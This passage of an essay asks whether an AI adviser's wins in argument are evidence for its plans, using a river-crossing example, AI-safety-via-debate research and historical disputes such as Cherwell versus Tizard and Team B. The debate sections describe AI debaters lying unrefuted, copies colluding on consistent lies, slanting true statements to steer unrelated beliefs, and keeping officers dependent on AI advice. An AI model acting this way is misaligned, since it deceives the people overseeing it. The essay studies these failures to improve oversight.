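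The commander is close to this position if her AI wins nearly every exchange. Suppose that it wins 98 per cent of them when its plan is right and 96 per cent when its plan is wrong. Suppose too that exactly one of the two plans is right, and that in past exercises the AI recommended the right one four times in five, so that she starts at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. With N again standing for the claim that the northern plan is right, and W for a win by the AI, which favours it:

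P(W | N) / P(W | not-N) = 0.98 / 0.96 ≈ 1.02

The win multiplies her odds by 1.02 and takes her from 80 per cent to 80.3. She would need about 41 such wins, all independent of one another, to learn as much as she learned from a single win at the earlier ratio of 2.33. If the AI loses, the calculation is

P(not-W | N) / P(not-W | not-N) = 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.5

Her odds fall to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. The next table starts from 80 per cent each time and shows what happens as the AI gets better at winning with either plan.

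| AI wins when right / when wrong | Likelihood ratio of a win | Chance its plan is right after a win | Chance its plan is right after a loss | How often it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 2.33 | 90% | 63% | 38% |
| 90% / 70% | 1.29 | 84% | 57% | 14% |
| 98% / 96% | 1.02 | 80.3% | 67% | 2.4% |
| 100% / 100% | 1.00 | 80% | – | never |

The figures are invented, but they show that a loss can remain a useful warning after a win has become almost worthless as evidence. The warning would be rare, however. Out of 1,000 plans from the AI in the third row, 200 would be wrong, and the AI would win the argument for 192 of those. It would lose only 24 arguments in total, 16 of them while defending a plan that was right.

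In the comments beneath *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky explains why a loss matters. A listener's confidence should rise with each point the clever arguer makes and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because she then learns that he has no more points. If his case was weak by his own standards, she should end up less confident than she began. If an AI always has another point, the commander cannot find out how many it had left.

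She also needs to know why the AI lost. Suppose that technical faults make it lose another five exchanges in every hundred, whichever plan is right. It then loses 7 per cent of the time when right and 9 per cent when wrong, and a loss lowers her confidence only to 76 per cent. One commenter suggests that the rival box owner might have secretly paid the arguer to make a bad case. Similarly, an enemy who had tampered with the planner might get it to lose an argument on purpose.

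With the AI in the third row, neither result would change which crossing is the better bet, since she would still be 67 per cent confident in the northern plan after a loss. A loss would reverse her choice only if her initial confidence had been below two thirds, and a win only if it had been between 49.5 and 50 per cent. A loss still gives her good reason to look harder at the plan before committing the corps, but after a win she should act as she would have without the debate.

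All of this depends on how often the AI wins with a wrong plan, which the commander can estimate using Alexander's way out of the labyrinth. In a rehearsal, she could have the AI argue for the north against her staff and then, in a fresh session, argue for the south. If it wins both times, it has won at least once with the worse plan. After a dozen such pairs, she would know whether her AI is closer to the first row of the table or the third.

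### Judging the adviser and judging the plan

So far, the critic's case is about one plan on one night. The AI's performance may still be good evidence on the separate question of whether it knows more than the staff.

Suppose that during the argument the AI gives the load limits of eight bridges from memory, and the commander's engineers confirm all eight. The chief of staff gets five right. Skill in argument does not explain the AI's correct answers, so the commander has good reason to think it knows the roads better than the chief of staff does. But the AI could have quoted the same limits while arguing for the south. Her evidence that the AI knows more may therefore have a likelihood ratio of 5 or 10, while her evidence that its plan is better has a ratio close to 1.

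If the AI's recommendation came from its knowledge, that knowledge is a reason for her to trust its recommendations more, including this one. But she would have had the same reason if the AI had only named its preferred crossing. The 80 per cent in the example already includes what she knows about the adviser from past exercises, and winning the argument shows only that it argues well, which she also knew. If someone assigned the AI its conclusion, she cannot start at 80 per cent, because that figure came from cases in which it chose for itself.

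The AI can therefore be the best-informed adviser in the headquarters even though its victory over the chief of staff in argument is almost no evidence of this. What she has learned about its knowledge helps her decide whom to consult and how much weight to give a recommendation given without argument. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that trust in such systems should rest on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. A headquarters could gather evidence of all three over many exercises before a real operation.

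### True warnings

The obvious reply is that a commander who discounts all argument will also discount true warnings. Suppose the AI tells her, an hour before the southern crossing, that an upstream dam is about to release water and the river will rise a metre by dawn. If she treats this the way Alexander treats a new theory of the Bronze Age, she will agree that it sounds convincing but go ahead with the crossing.

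Alexander thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or Velikovskians, but he admits that they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He limits his own refusal mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. His policy also works best where there are established experts to defer to. He could rely on archaeologists, but nobody has spent a career studying tonight's crossing, and a commander who keeps to her starting view may only be following her chief of staff's habits.

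Yudkowsky warns against the same misuse, telling readers not to use the clever arguer as a "Fully General Counterargument" against whatever they dislike. He writes that if the cleverest arguer in the world points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. In the sequel, he adds that a blue stamp on box B remains evidence no matter who points it out.

The reply shows that a commander should not stop listening to the AI, but it does not show that winning an argument is evidence of expertise. The warning about the dam deserves her attention because it is specific, one call to the engineers upstream could settle it, and losing a brigade in the flood would be far worse than losing ten minutes. These reasons would hold even if the AI had lost every other point that evening. She can look into each of the AI's claims and still give it no credit for out-arguing her chief of staff.

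Warnings that she cannot check are harder to judge. If the AI says that the enemy commander has guessed where she will cross, she has nobody to call to confirm it. If she discounts the warning, she may ignore a true one, and the critic has no remedy for that. But heeding every such warning would be worse if the AI can produce an equally convincing one whether or not the danger exists, because it could then talk her out of any plan. The best she can do is ask how often its earlier warnings of this kind proved right.

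She may also discount the AI's wins selectively. When the AI argues for the north, a commander who already prefers the south is likely to remember that it can argue for anything. She could decide how much weight to give a win before she hears which plan the AI favours, and then keep to that figure. She should not count a win against the plan. Even a likelihood ratio of 1.02 favours the plan very slightly, so if she started out 80 per cent confident in the northern crossing, it would be a mistake to reject it because the AI had defended it too well.

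## The view that an equally able opponent keeps argument informative

The AI's wins told the commander so little because it was arguing against people who could not keep up with it. Someone who still believes in argument can accept this and change the opponent. Suppose a second AI, equal in ability to the first, argues for the southern crossing, and suppose again that exactly one plan is right. The AI in the earlier example won 98 per cent of exchanges with a right plan and 96 per cent with a wrong one. Two equal AIs cannot both have such a record against each other, because whenever one wins the other loses. If the side with the right plan wins a share p of the debates, the side with the wrong plan wins 1 − p, so

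P(win | plan right) / P(win | plan wrong) = p / (1 − p)

Suppose two equally able arguers take opposite sides, and the one with the true position wins with probability p. An arguer is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to win when its position is true as when it is false. This ratio is 1.5 at p = 0.6 and 2.33 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.5 it is 1, so a win is no evidence that the position is true. The case for a matched opponent therefore depends on a truth advantage, meaning that the same arguer wins more often when its position is true.

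Goldman's criterion, as he stated it, would still fail even if the truth advantage were large, since neither of two copies of the same AI can be the greater expert. But the commander would no longer need to find the greater expert, because a win would be evidence about the plan itself. It would also matter less that somebody had assigned the AIs their conclusions, since each plan would have an equally skilled advocate.

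### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The best-known argument for a truth advantage is in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

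An example from Irving and colleagues shows why an equally able opponent might keep argument informative. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to maintain that the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above and below the spot, and offers to reveal a pixel there. The liar now needs another lie that fits the first one and the rest of the picture, while the honest debater only has to describe what is there. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

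Their rules also differ from those of an ordinary argument. A debater can win by refuting a single claim, even if she ignores the rest of what her opponent said. This removes much of the advantage of making many claims, which helped the AI against the chief of staff. The debaters may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend a plan that both consider hopeless. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) says that, in the original approach, a debater's inability to refute the other side could count as reliable proof of that side's position. Goldman considered an unanswered point much weaker evidence, but he was not assuming that the opponent was equally able and had every incentive to answer.

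### From a war plan to one bridge

Debate can help a weak judge because the debaters narrow the dispute until she can settle it herself. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that has written a large program and another that looks for faults in it. The dispute moves from the whole program to one function, then to one step of that function, and finally to which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

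The river crossing could go the same way. The northern AI says its plan will succeed, and the southern AI objects that the force on the far bank will run out of supplies. The northern AI answers that the force needs 1,200 tonnes a day and will get 1,500, because 100 lorries will each make one trip with 15 tonnes. The southern AI accepts the number of lorries but disputes the load. Every lorry has to cross a small bridge six kilometres behind the river, and a lorry weighs 13 tonnes empty and 28 fully loaded. The northern AI says the bridge will bear 30 tonnes. The southern AI says flood damage has reduced the limit to 20, in which case each lorry could carry only 7 tonnes and the force would get 700 tonnes a day. The commander sends an engineer to inspect the bridge.

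If the engineer reports a limit of 20 tonnes, the northern plan fails as it stands, and the commander understands why. If he reports 30, she has directly learned only that one bridge is sound, and a crossing depends on hundreds of such facts. She can infer more only because the southern AI was trying to win and chose to contest this bridge. Irving and colleagues compare the possible arguments to a huge tree, of which a debate follows one branch. When strong opponents choose the branch, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. If the southern AI had picked the bridge at random, the engineer's report of 30 tonnes would tell her almost nothing about the rest of the plan.

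### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, to show how far this narrowing could extend a judge's reach. Their judge can do only polynomial-time work, which means roughly that the effort stays manageable as questions get longer. On his own, he can answer the questions in the class called P. If someone hands him a proposed solution to check, he can also deal with the class NP. In a debate, the defender of an answer should win if

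there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … the judge accepts

Here the x's are the defender's statements and the y's are the opponent's. With enough rounds, this formula covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long that takes. Perfect play in the board game Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is one such problem. The formula is also much stricter than Goldman's test, because it requires the winner to have an answer to every possible objection, not just the ones her rival happened to raise.

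The proof relies on the same narrowing as the bridge example. Suppose a computer model simulates the night's troop movements in 1,024 steps, and the AIs disagree about where the corps will be at dawn. The northern AI states the position at the end and at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains an error. They repeat this process on that half, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one step, which an officer can check with a map.

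The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly before a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that the AIs may never learn a winning strategy for the truth in training, even if one exists. In their model, a few wrong verdicts can also lead to many more wrong answers. They think AI's main advantage over people is less likely to be computing power than facts about the world that people have not learned. An AI that has learned from thousands of past battles that a certain kind of crossing tends to fail may have no chain of small steps to show the commander.

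### When competing advocates bring out the facts

Economists had studied a similar question decades earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between people who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties provide verifiable information, so they can withhold a damaging report but cannot forge a favourable one.

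A sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. If the commander knows that a survey of the northern bank exists, and that the northern adviser wants her to cross there, she can take his failure to produce it as a sign that it is unfavorable. A commander who doesn't know about the survey can't draw that inference. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to help such a decision maker, but that she needs less prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, the southern adviser would produce the survey. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restate the condition for full disclosure, which is that some party must want the facts known, whatever they are.

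This view answers Yudkowsky's coin example well. In the example, a speaker who has seen ten flips truthfully reports three that came up heads and doesn't mention the other seven. A second speaker who had seen the same flips and wanted the listener to believe the coin was biased toward tails would report those seven. The listener would then know all ten results and would not have to guess how either speaker chose which flips to report.

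A headquarters could easily fail to meet the condition. If a fuel shortage would harm both crossings equally, neither AI gains by mentioning it. The commander could have a third AI argue against crossing at all, or let the debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues propose.

She should also let each AI examine the data behind both plans. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies that can each reveal only how well its own drug works. If both stay silent, each sells to 25 per cent of consumers, and if both reveal, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20 per cent and its silent rival to 40, so neither reveals anything. If each company could publish results about its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

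Their model also assumes that nobody can drown out another party's information with useless messages. An AI can write more than any commander can read, so a debate needs strict limits on length. Under those limits, a debater who discloses one fact has to leave out another. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when informants have to give something up to disclose verifiable information, a decision maker can be worse off with more informants, since each may reveal less when others reveal more.

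### Flaws that neither side can find

The bridge example worked because the southern AI knew where the northern plan was weak. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people about physics problems, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater says it has no factor below some value X and none above X, so it must be prime. One of the two claims about factors is false, but the honest debater can't tell which.

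A flaw could be hidden in a military plan in the same way. Suppose the northern AI divides the crossing into ten phases, each phase into ten movements and each movement into ten tasks. Both AIs have learned that night crossings on such a tight timetable nearly always go wrong, but neither can predict which of the 1,000 tasks will fail. If the southern AI challenges a task at random, it will almost certainly pick a sound one. It can then only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound plan. An experienced chief of staff who distrusts the plan but cannot say why is in the same position. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check.

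Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a different kind of debate to deal with this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how probable each part is, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low. They break that part down in the same way, and so on until a human judges the last one. The prover's reward for finding a real error in the estimates is proportional to the size of the error.

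Suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 tasks will fail and the estimator spreads its doubt evenly, giving each phase a 10 per cent chance of containing the failure. The prover can pick a phase that is probably sound, but the estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. The error falls to one point for a movement within that phase and to a tenth of a point for a single task. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, even though every task it picked was sound, and the estimator wins if neither side can locate the flaw.

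With this protection in place, the prover can lose even when its plan is correct. It can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the first version's definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, most would still favour the drug. A plan in which 1,000 independent tasks must all succeed is much less stable. If each task has a 99.99 per cent chance of success, the plan has a 90 per cent chance, but if each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the plan has only a 37 per cent chance. No commander could judge a single task precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

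When the prover has no stable argument, the protocol tends to reject its claim. This is sensible in training, where developers can withhold a reward and move on to the next question. For the commander, however, rejecting the northern crossing means waiting two days, which could be the worse mistake. The protocol may also favour plans with plenty of slack over bold ones, even when a bold plan is right. Its guarantee covers what AIs gain on average over many questions, so tonight's verdict could still be wrong.

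### True evidence, framed to mislead

An advocate can also mislead without saying anything false. The northern AI might accurately describe five successful night crossings, in all of which the enemy had no reserve. If the rules require the southern AI to dispute a particular statement, it has nothing to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. The southern AI can use that question to argue that the five crossings don't resemble this one.

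This remedy helps only with framing that affects the question under debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many sets of true statements can lead to the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose among them, and word and order the statements, to serve some other purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater slants its estimates by amounts too small to affect who wins, and the information this conveys about an unrelated matter builds up over the rounds. They propose checking for slants that persist across rounds, which reduces the problem without removing it.

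For the commander, the unrelated matter might be what to do after the crossing. The AIs could lead her to the correct site while one of them kept choosing examples of armies that won by pursuing the enemy beyond the river. She could then also come to favour a pursuit that nobody had debated.

### Copies that make the same mistake

An opponent could object to such framing if it noticed and had a reason to care, but a copy of the same AI may not notice or have a reason to care. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater that is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute, and they note that using the same model for both sides makes them equally capable. But using the same model also gives both sides the same blind spots. If the model wrongly believes that the enemy's tanks cannot move at night, neither copy will mention that they might.

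Some invented figures show how much the opponent's independence matters. Suppose a plan has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and an independent opponent would find such a flaw 80 per cent of the time and never report one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the chance that the plan is sound rises from 50 to 83 per cent. A copy that shares most of the first AI's errors might find only 10 per cent of the flaws the first AI missed. If the copy finds nothing, the chance rises only to 53 per cent.

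The commander could choose an opponent from another company, but the two AIs might then differ in skill, a problem that using a copy avoided. She can partly correct for this by running the debate a second time with their plans swapped. An AI that wins both debates is probably the better arguer. If the same plan wins both, that is some evidence in the plan's favor, though the two models may still share errors from the same doctrine and history.

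A shared aim could be worse than a shared blind spot, because copies with the same aim might deliberately leave each other's false statements unchallenged. Irving and colleagues make the debate strictly competitive because, if both sides could earn a reward for seeming honest, they might agree on a consistent set of lies. Competition rewards each AI for exposing the other, but only on points that affect the verdict. If both copies had learned to keep officers dependent on AI advice, neither would lose points for failing to mention that the staff could have settled the question with a map.

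### What the enemy will do

An engineer could settle the dispute about supplies by inspecting a bridge, but a dispute about the enemy reserve may depend on a decision that the enemy commander has not yet made. Irving and colleagues say that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. The enemy's decision will be revealed, but only after the commander receiving the advice has chosen a crossing.

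One reply is to treat the enemy as the other player in a game. The southern AI names the most damaging thing the enemy could do, the northern AI says how the corps would respond, and they continue until one side has no good move. This resembles the Go example and could expose a plan with no answer to an obvious counterattack. But the rules of Go determine the result of every move, while the two AIs would also have to argue about results, such as what happens when a tank battalion meets a minefield in the dark. Requiring a plan to survive the enemy's best possible reply also means rejecting plans that fail only against replies the enemy will probably never think of, and a commander who applied this test strictly might never approve a river crossing.

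The halving method fails if the AIs argue about what the enemy will probably do. Irving and colleagues explain that when chance affects each step, a dishonest debater can choose the outcome of each one. Suppose the northern AI forecasts that the enemy reserve will be delayed at ten successive points, and each delay has an independent 30 per cent chance of happening. An officer who examined any one delay would find it believable, but the chance of all ten is about six in a million. The southern AI could answer with an equally believable sequence that ends in disaster. However, a dishonest opponent could answer a fair forecast in the same way, and the paper leaves this problem open.

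Irving and colleagues also suggest that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. The southern AI might argue that nobody can tell which way the reserve will move, and the northern AI would then need better evidence than a guess, such as an intercepted order. If it had none, the commander would at least know that her choice of crossing rested on a guess about the enemy. But debate would be useless if an AI could win every argument by pleading ignorance. Irving and colleagues note that people would notice an AI that did this too often, but might not notice when an AI should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to say so.

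## Whether the better arguer was right among human advisers

Goldman's criterion works only if people who argue better are more often right. Critics of AI advisers tend to grant that this was true among humans, but the 70 per cent in the earlier calculations was invented. Experiments modelled on courtroom testimony suggest that the real figure depends heavily on how hard the question is.

### Experts paid to mislead

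Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, studied when competing experts help a jury. They used maths problems because the answers, unlike most verdicts, are undisputed. Students had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank.

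Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants at random and showed them the answer. One of these experts earned 50 cents for every student who then chose correctly, and the other earned the same for every student who chose wrongly. The students knew the experts were opponents but not which one was on their side, and either expert could lie. In the basic version, each expert only stated an answer. In other versions, the experts also exchanged reasons, paid a fine for lying, or faced a check that replaced false answers with true ones.

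The table gives the estimated earnings per problem in cents. "Weaker" students had SAT maths scores below the median for the group, and "hard" problems were those that fewer than half of the students solved without experts.

| What the experts did | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Stated an answer | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
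| Exchanged reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Paid $1 for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Paid $15 for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Always faced a check | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Faced a check half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

A student who answers every problem and gets a share p of them right earns 50p − 50(1 − p) cents, or 100p − 50. Earnings of 7 cents therefore correspond to 57 per cent right answers, and 27 cents to 77 per cent. (The figures come from a regression, which is how one of them exceeds the 50 cents that anyone could earn.)

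Conflicting answers alone did not help the weaker students. This is consistent with Milgrom and Roberts's theory of competition, since these experts were free to lie. When the experts also gave reasons, each had three turns to do so, either choosing from a menu of sound and unsound reasons or using their own words, and the students then read the transcript. The weaker students earned almost four times as much as they did from answers alone, and their remaining gap with the stronger students was no longer statistically significant.

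On hard problems, the same exchange of reasons did not help students, who earned 12 cents with it and 13 without. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts accused each other of lying. On an easy problem, a student can check a reason against the problem itself, which is direct argumentative justification. A commander who cannot assess a forecast about the enemy reserve is like a student with a hard problem.

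Both experts also knew the answer, so the students were trying to identify the honest expert, not the more knowledgeable one. The "weaker" students were not very weak, since some had scored higher than 87 per cent of test-takers nationally.

Fines did help on hard problems, even a fine of $1, although a small fine did not always make lying unprofitable, because an expert could still gain $5.50 by fooling all 11 students. The results for occasional checks are harder to believe. On hard problems, students lost 9 cents when experts faced a check half the time, earned 43 cents when there was also a $1 fine for getting caught, and earned only 14 cents when the fine was $2. The theory does not explain such a jump, so the broad pattern in the table is more trustworthy than any single figure.

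### Influence without better advice

An adviser can also gain influence without giving any reasons. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies in which 802 participants bet on whether a lottery would come up black or white. In each of 20 rounds, they chose one of two programmed advisers to pick their colour, then saw what the other would have picked.

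Both advisers had the same evidence. The honest adviser always reported it truthfully. The strategic adviser did the same whenever it had been chosen by the participant. When it had been ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence.

The strategic adviser was never more likely to be right than the honest one, but when the evidence was weak, participants chose it more and more often as the rounds went on. In one experiment, with 45 people and the evidence at its most uncertain, the trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Groups of five that voted by majority also came to choose the strategic adviser more often, as did 50 pairs who discussed each choice. The effect was generally weaker when the evidence was stronger, and it disappeared among participants who earned nothing for winning bets.

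The trick works because an ignored adviser has little to lose. Kurvers and colleagues assume that a client's trust in two advisers, w₁ and w₂, adds up to 1 and that after each round the trust in the second becomes

w₂c₂² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

where c is the probability that each adviser had given to the colour that came up. Say the client's trust in the first adviser is 0.8. He reports a 5/9 chance of black, which is what the evidence supports. If the second adviser agrees, nothing changes. If he declares himself certain of white and white comes up, his trust rises from 0.2 to 0.56 and the client switches to him. If black comes up, his trust falls to zero, but the client was ignoring him anyway.

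The participants behaved roughly like this. They were most likely to switch after losing a bet that the other adviser had opposed. Switching did not harm them because the strategic adviser became honest as soon as they chose it, which a real adviser might not do. Human advisers in related experiments used a milder version of the strategy. When ignored, they exaggerated their confidence but did not contradict the evidence.

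These studies included no arguments, so they don't test Goldman's criterion, but they do show how a novice can misread a track record. If the commander's northern crossing fails, she will remember that her chief of staff opposed it. To find out whether he knew something or was only guessing, she would have to look at all his advice, including the times he opposed a plan that worked.

### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing of German houses

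In early 1942 the Royal Navy wanted some of Britain's long-range bombers for the war at sea, and members of Parliament were asking whether bombing Germany was worthwhile. On 30 March Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent Churchill a short memo in favour of bombing. He estimated from German raids on British cities that each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each bomber to carry about 40 tons in its lifetime, and Britain to build 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. He calculated that if half their bombs hit the built-up areas of Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes. Cherwell saw "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

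Sir Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, checked Cherwell's arithmetic. The official programme provided for 8,115 aircraft after the navy's share, and from experience he expected 85 per cent of any programme to be delivered, or about 7,000. Cherwell had also assumed that every bomber would fly about 14 missions within the period, which meant that all of them would be lost by the end of it. Tizard thought crews would find it much harder to hit towns at night than Cherwell supposed.

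| By mid-1943 | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons of bombs carried to Germany | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share falling on built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Tons falling on built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People made homeless, at 100 to 200 a ton | 20 to 40 million | 5 to 10 million |

The last row applies Cherwell's rate to both men's tonnages. This overstates the destruction under both forecasts, because later bombs often fall on houses already destroyed. Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* repeats the common story that Tizard found Cherwell's estimate five times too high and the physicist Patrick Blackett found it six times too high, but Tizard's own figures imply a factor of four.

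Tizard (1942), in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, concluded that the bombing policy could not be decisive before the middle of 1943. In *Extract from a letter dated 20/4/42, from Sir Henry Tizard* (1942), he told the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he accepted the policy but thought it would succeed only on a much larger scale. He feared that Britain might lose the war at sea while it waited.

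Two days later, Cherwell (1942) replied in *Letter, Lord Cherwell to Henry Tizard, 22/4/42* that even a campaign on Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. He said he had used the round number of 10,000 bombers partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations". This did little to defend his numbers, and Tizard had not denied that the damage would be severe, but had disputed that it would be decisive. By Goldman's measure, Tizard argued better in this exchange.

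Tizard was also nearer the truth than Cherwell. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), bombing made 7.5 million Germans homeless and destroyed or heavily damaged 3.6 million homes, about a fifth of the total. These figures cover the whole war, including nearly two more years of bombing than Cherwell had allowed for and a large American force he had left out. The novelist and scientist C.P. Snow said in a lecture that the post-war survey had found the estimates ten times too high (*Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy*, The Harvard Crimson, 1960). If that refers to the number of homeless by mid-1943, it implies about 2 million, which would mean that Tizard had been too optimistic as well.

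These comparisons are a little unfair to Cherwell. His forecast depended on Britain concentrating its bombers on German towns, and commanders sent many of them elsewhere. But part of his advice was weak on the evidence he had at the time. A study of bombing photographs that he had initiated in 1941 found that fewer than a third of the sorties it examined had come within five miles of the target. A new radio navigation aid gave him some reason to hope for better accuracy, but hardly enough to call the towns "easy to find and hit".

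Cherwell's claim about morale may have been weaker still, and Tizard's arithmetic did not address it. Cherwell had cited signs of strain in Hull. *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), a survey of Hull and Birmingham by the scientists J.D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, is dated 8 April, nine days after Cherwell's minute. It found anxiety in the two cities but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health. A listener who judged the exchange over aircraft and tonnage could have missed this problem.

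### What decided the bombing dispute

Tizard lost, and in Snow's account, people with more power defeated the minority view in secret, some of them calling Tizard a defeatist. Cherwell certainly had far more influence than Tizard on Churchill, who passed Cherwell's minute to the Defence Committee. But Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, objects that critics greatly overstate Cherwell's influence, and points out that other scientific advisers questioned his estimates.

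The dates partly support Langworth. The air force had settled on bombing cities by late 1941, and it issued the directive for the new campaign on 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before Cherwell wrote. Its leaders also believed that a change of policy would disrupt the country's whole programme of war production. Sinclair and the head of the air force, Sir Charles Portal, called Cherwell's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but they already wanted to bomb Germany. They warned Churchill that the results depended on production, losses, accuracy and keeping the bombers on the task. Two weeks later, Tizard questioned three of these conditions. Cherwell's access to Churchill probably did more to protect the existing policy from its critics than to create it.

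In April the government tried to settle the matter by asking a novice, the High Court judge Mr Justice Singleton, to estimate what 6, 12 and 18 months of bombing would achieve. He reported after five weeks. He could not say which estimate of Britain's own lost production was correct, or whether the German raids had seriously damaged British morale, so he had nothing to measure the forecasts against. The head of the navy then cited his report as support for using more aircraft at sea, and Portal answered that it proved nothing.

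Singleton had legal training and far more time than the commander's hour, but he still couldn't choose between the experts. A series of successful raids that spring helped the air force most, especially the one on 30 May, when about a thousand bombers heavily damaged a third of Cologne. The raid showed that a very large force could wreck a city, which Tizard had not disputed, but it didn't show whether wrecking cities would win the war.

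### Team B

In the Team B exercise of 1976, the side that argued better was wrong on several points that people could later check. A board of outside advisers to the US president believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. George H.W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let outsiders study its secret evidence and write a rival estimate. The best known of the three panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic objectives. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, worked with him. Pipes and his colleagues acknowledged in their report that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held.

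The two sides met at the CIA in November. The agency's side was mostly young analysts, who were no match for Nitze and Pipes. Pipes later recalled that one question left an analyst with his mouth open, unable to answer. A CIA official compared the meeting to a high school football team playing the Washington Redskins. It was about as clear a win by Goldman's formal standard as a novice could see.

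Later evidence went against the winners. They thought that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about half that many. They also suggested that the Soviet navy might already have secretly deployed a system for tracking submarines without using sound, though they had no proof that it could track them that way. Soviet submarines did carry some sensors for detecting wakes, but no system that seriously threatened American missile submarines ever came to light. CIA analysts could not have rebutted the claim about a secret system if a lack of evidence was taken as a sign of concealment.

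The largest question was whether the CIA was underestimating Soviet strength. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency's forecasts since the mid-1970s had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces, so on that subject Team B had been pushing the CIA in the wrong direction.

Team B's defenders reply that its main job was to assess what Soviet leaders wanted, not to count aircraft. Pipes argued that the CIA had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did, when Soviet generals were preparing to fight and win one. The defenders can also point out that the CIA had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. After the Cold War, Warsaw Pact documents came to light that included plans for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe, which supports part of Pipes's case. But an army can plan in detail for a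 war its government is desperate to avoid, and former Soviet officers and officials interviewed for a Pentagon study in the early 1990s described leaders who dreaded nuclear war more than American analysts had supposed.

The defence therefore justifies some of what Team B wrote about Soviet military thinking, but little of what it forecast. Pipes may have been right that the CIA reasoned badly, but that didn't make Team B's own forecasts correct. The meeting was also a poor test of who knew more about Soviet forces, because Nitze had decades of practice in such arguments and the organisers had picked the panel for its outlook, much as the lawyers in Gross's survey picked their witnesses.

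### Why famous disputes are poor evidence

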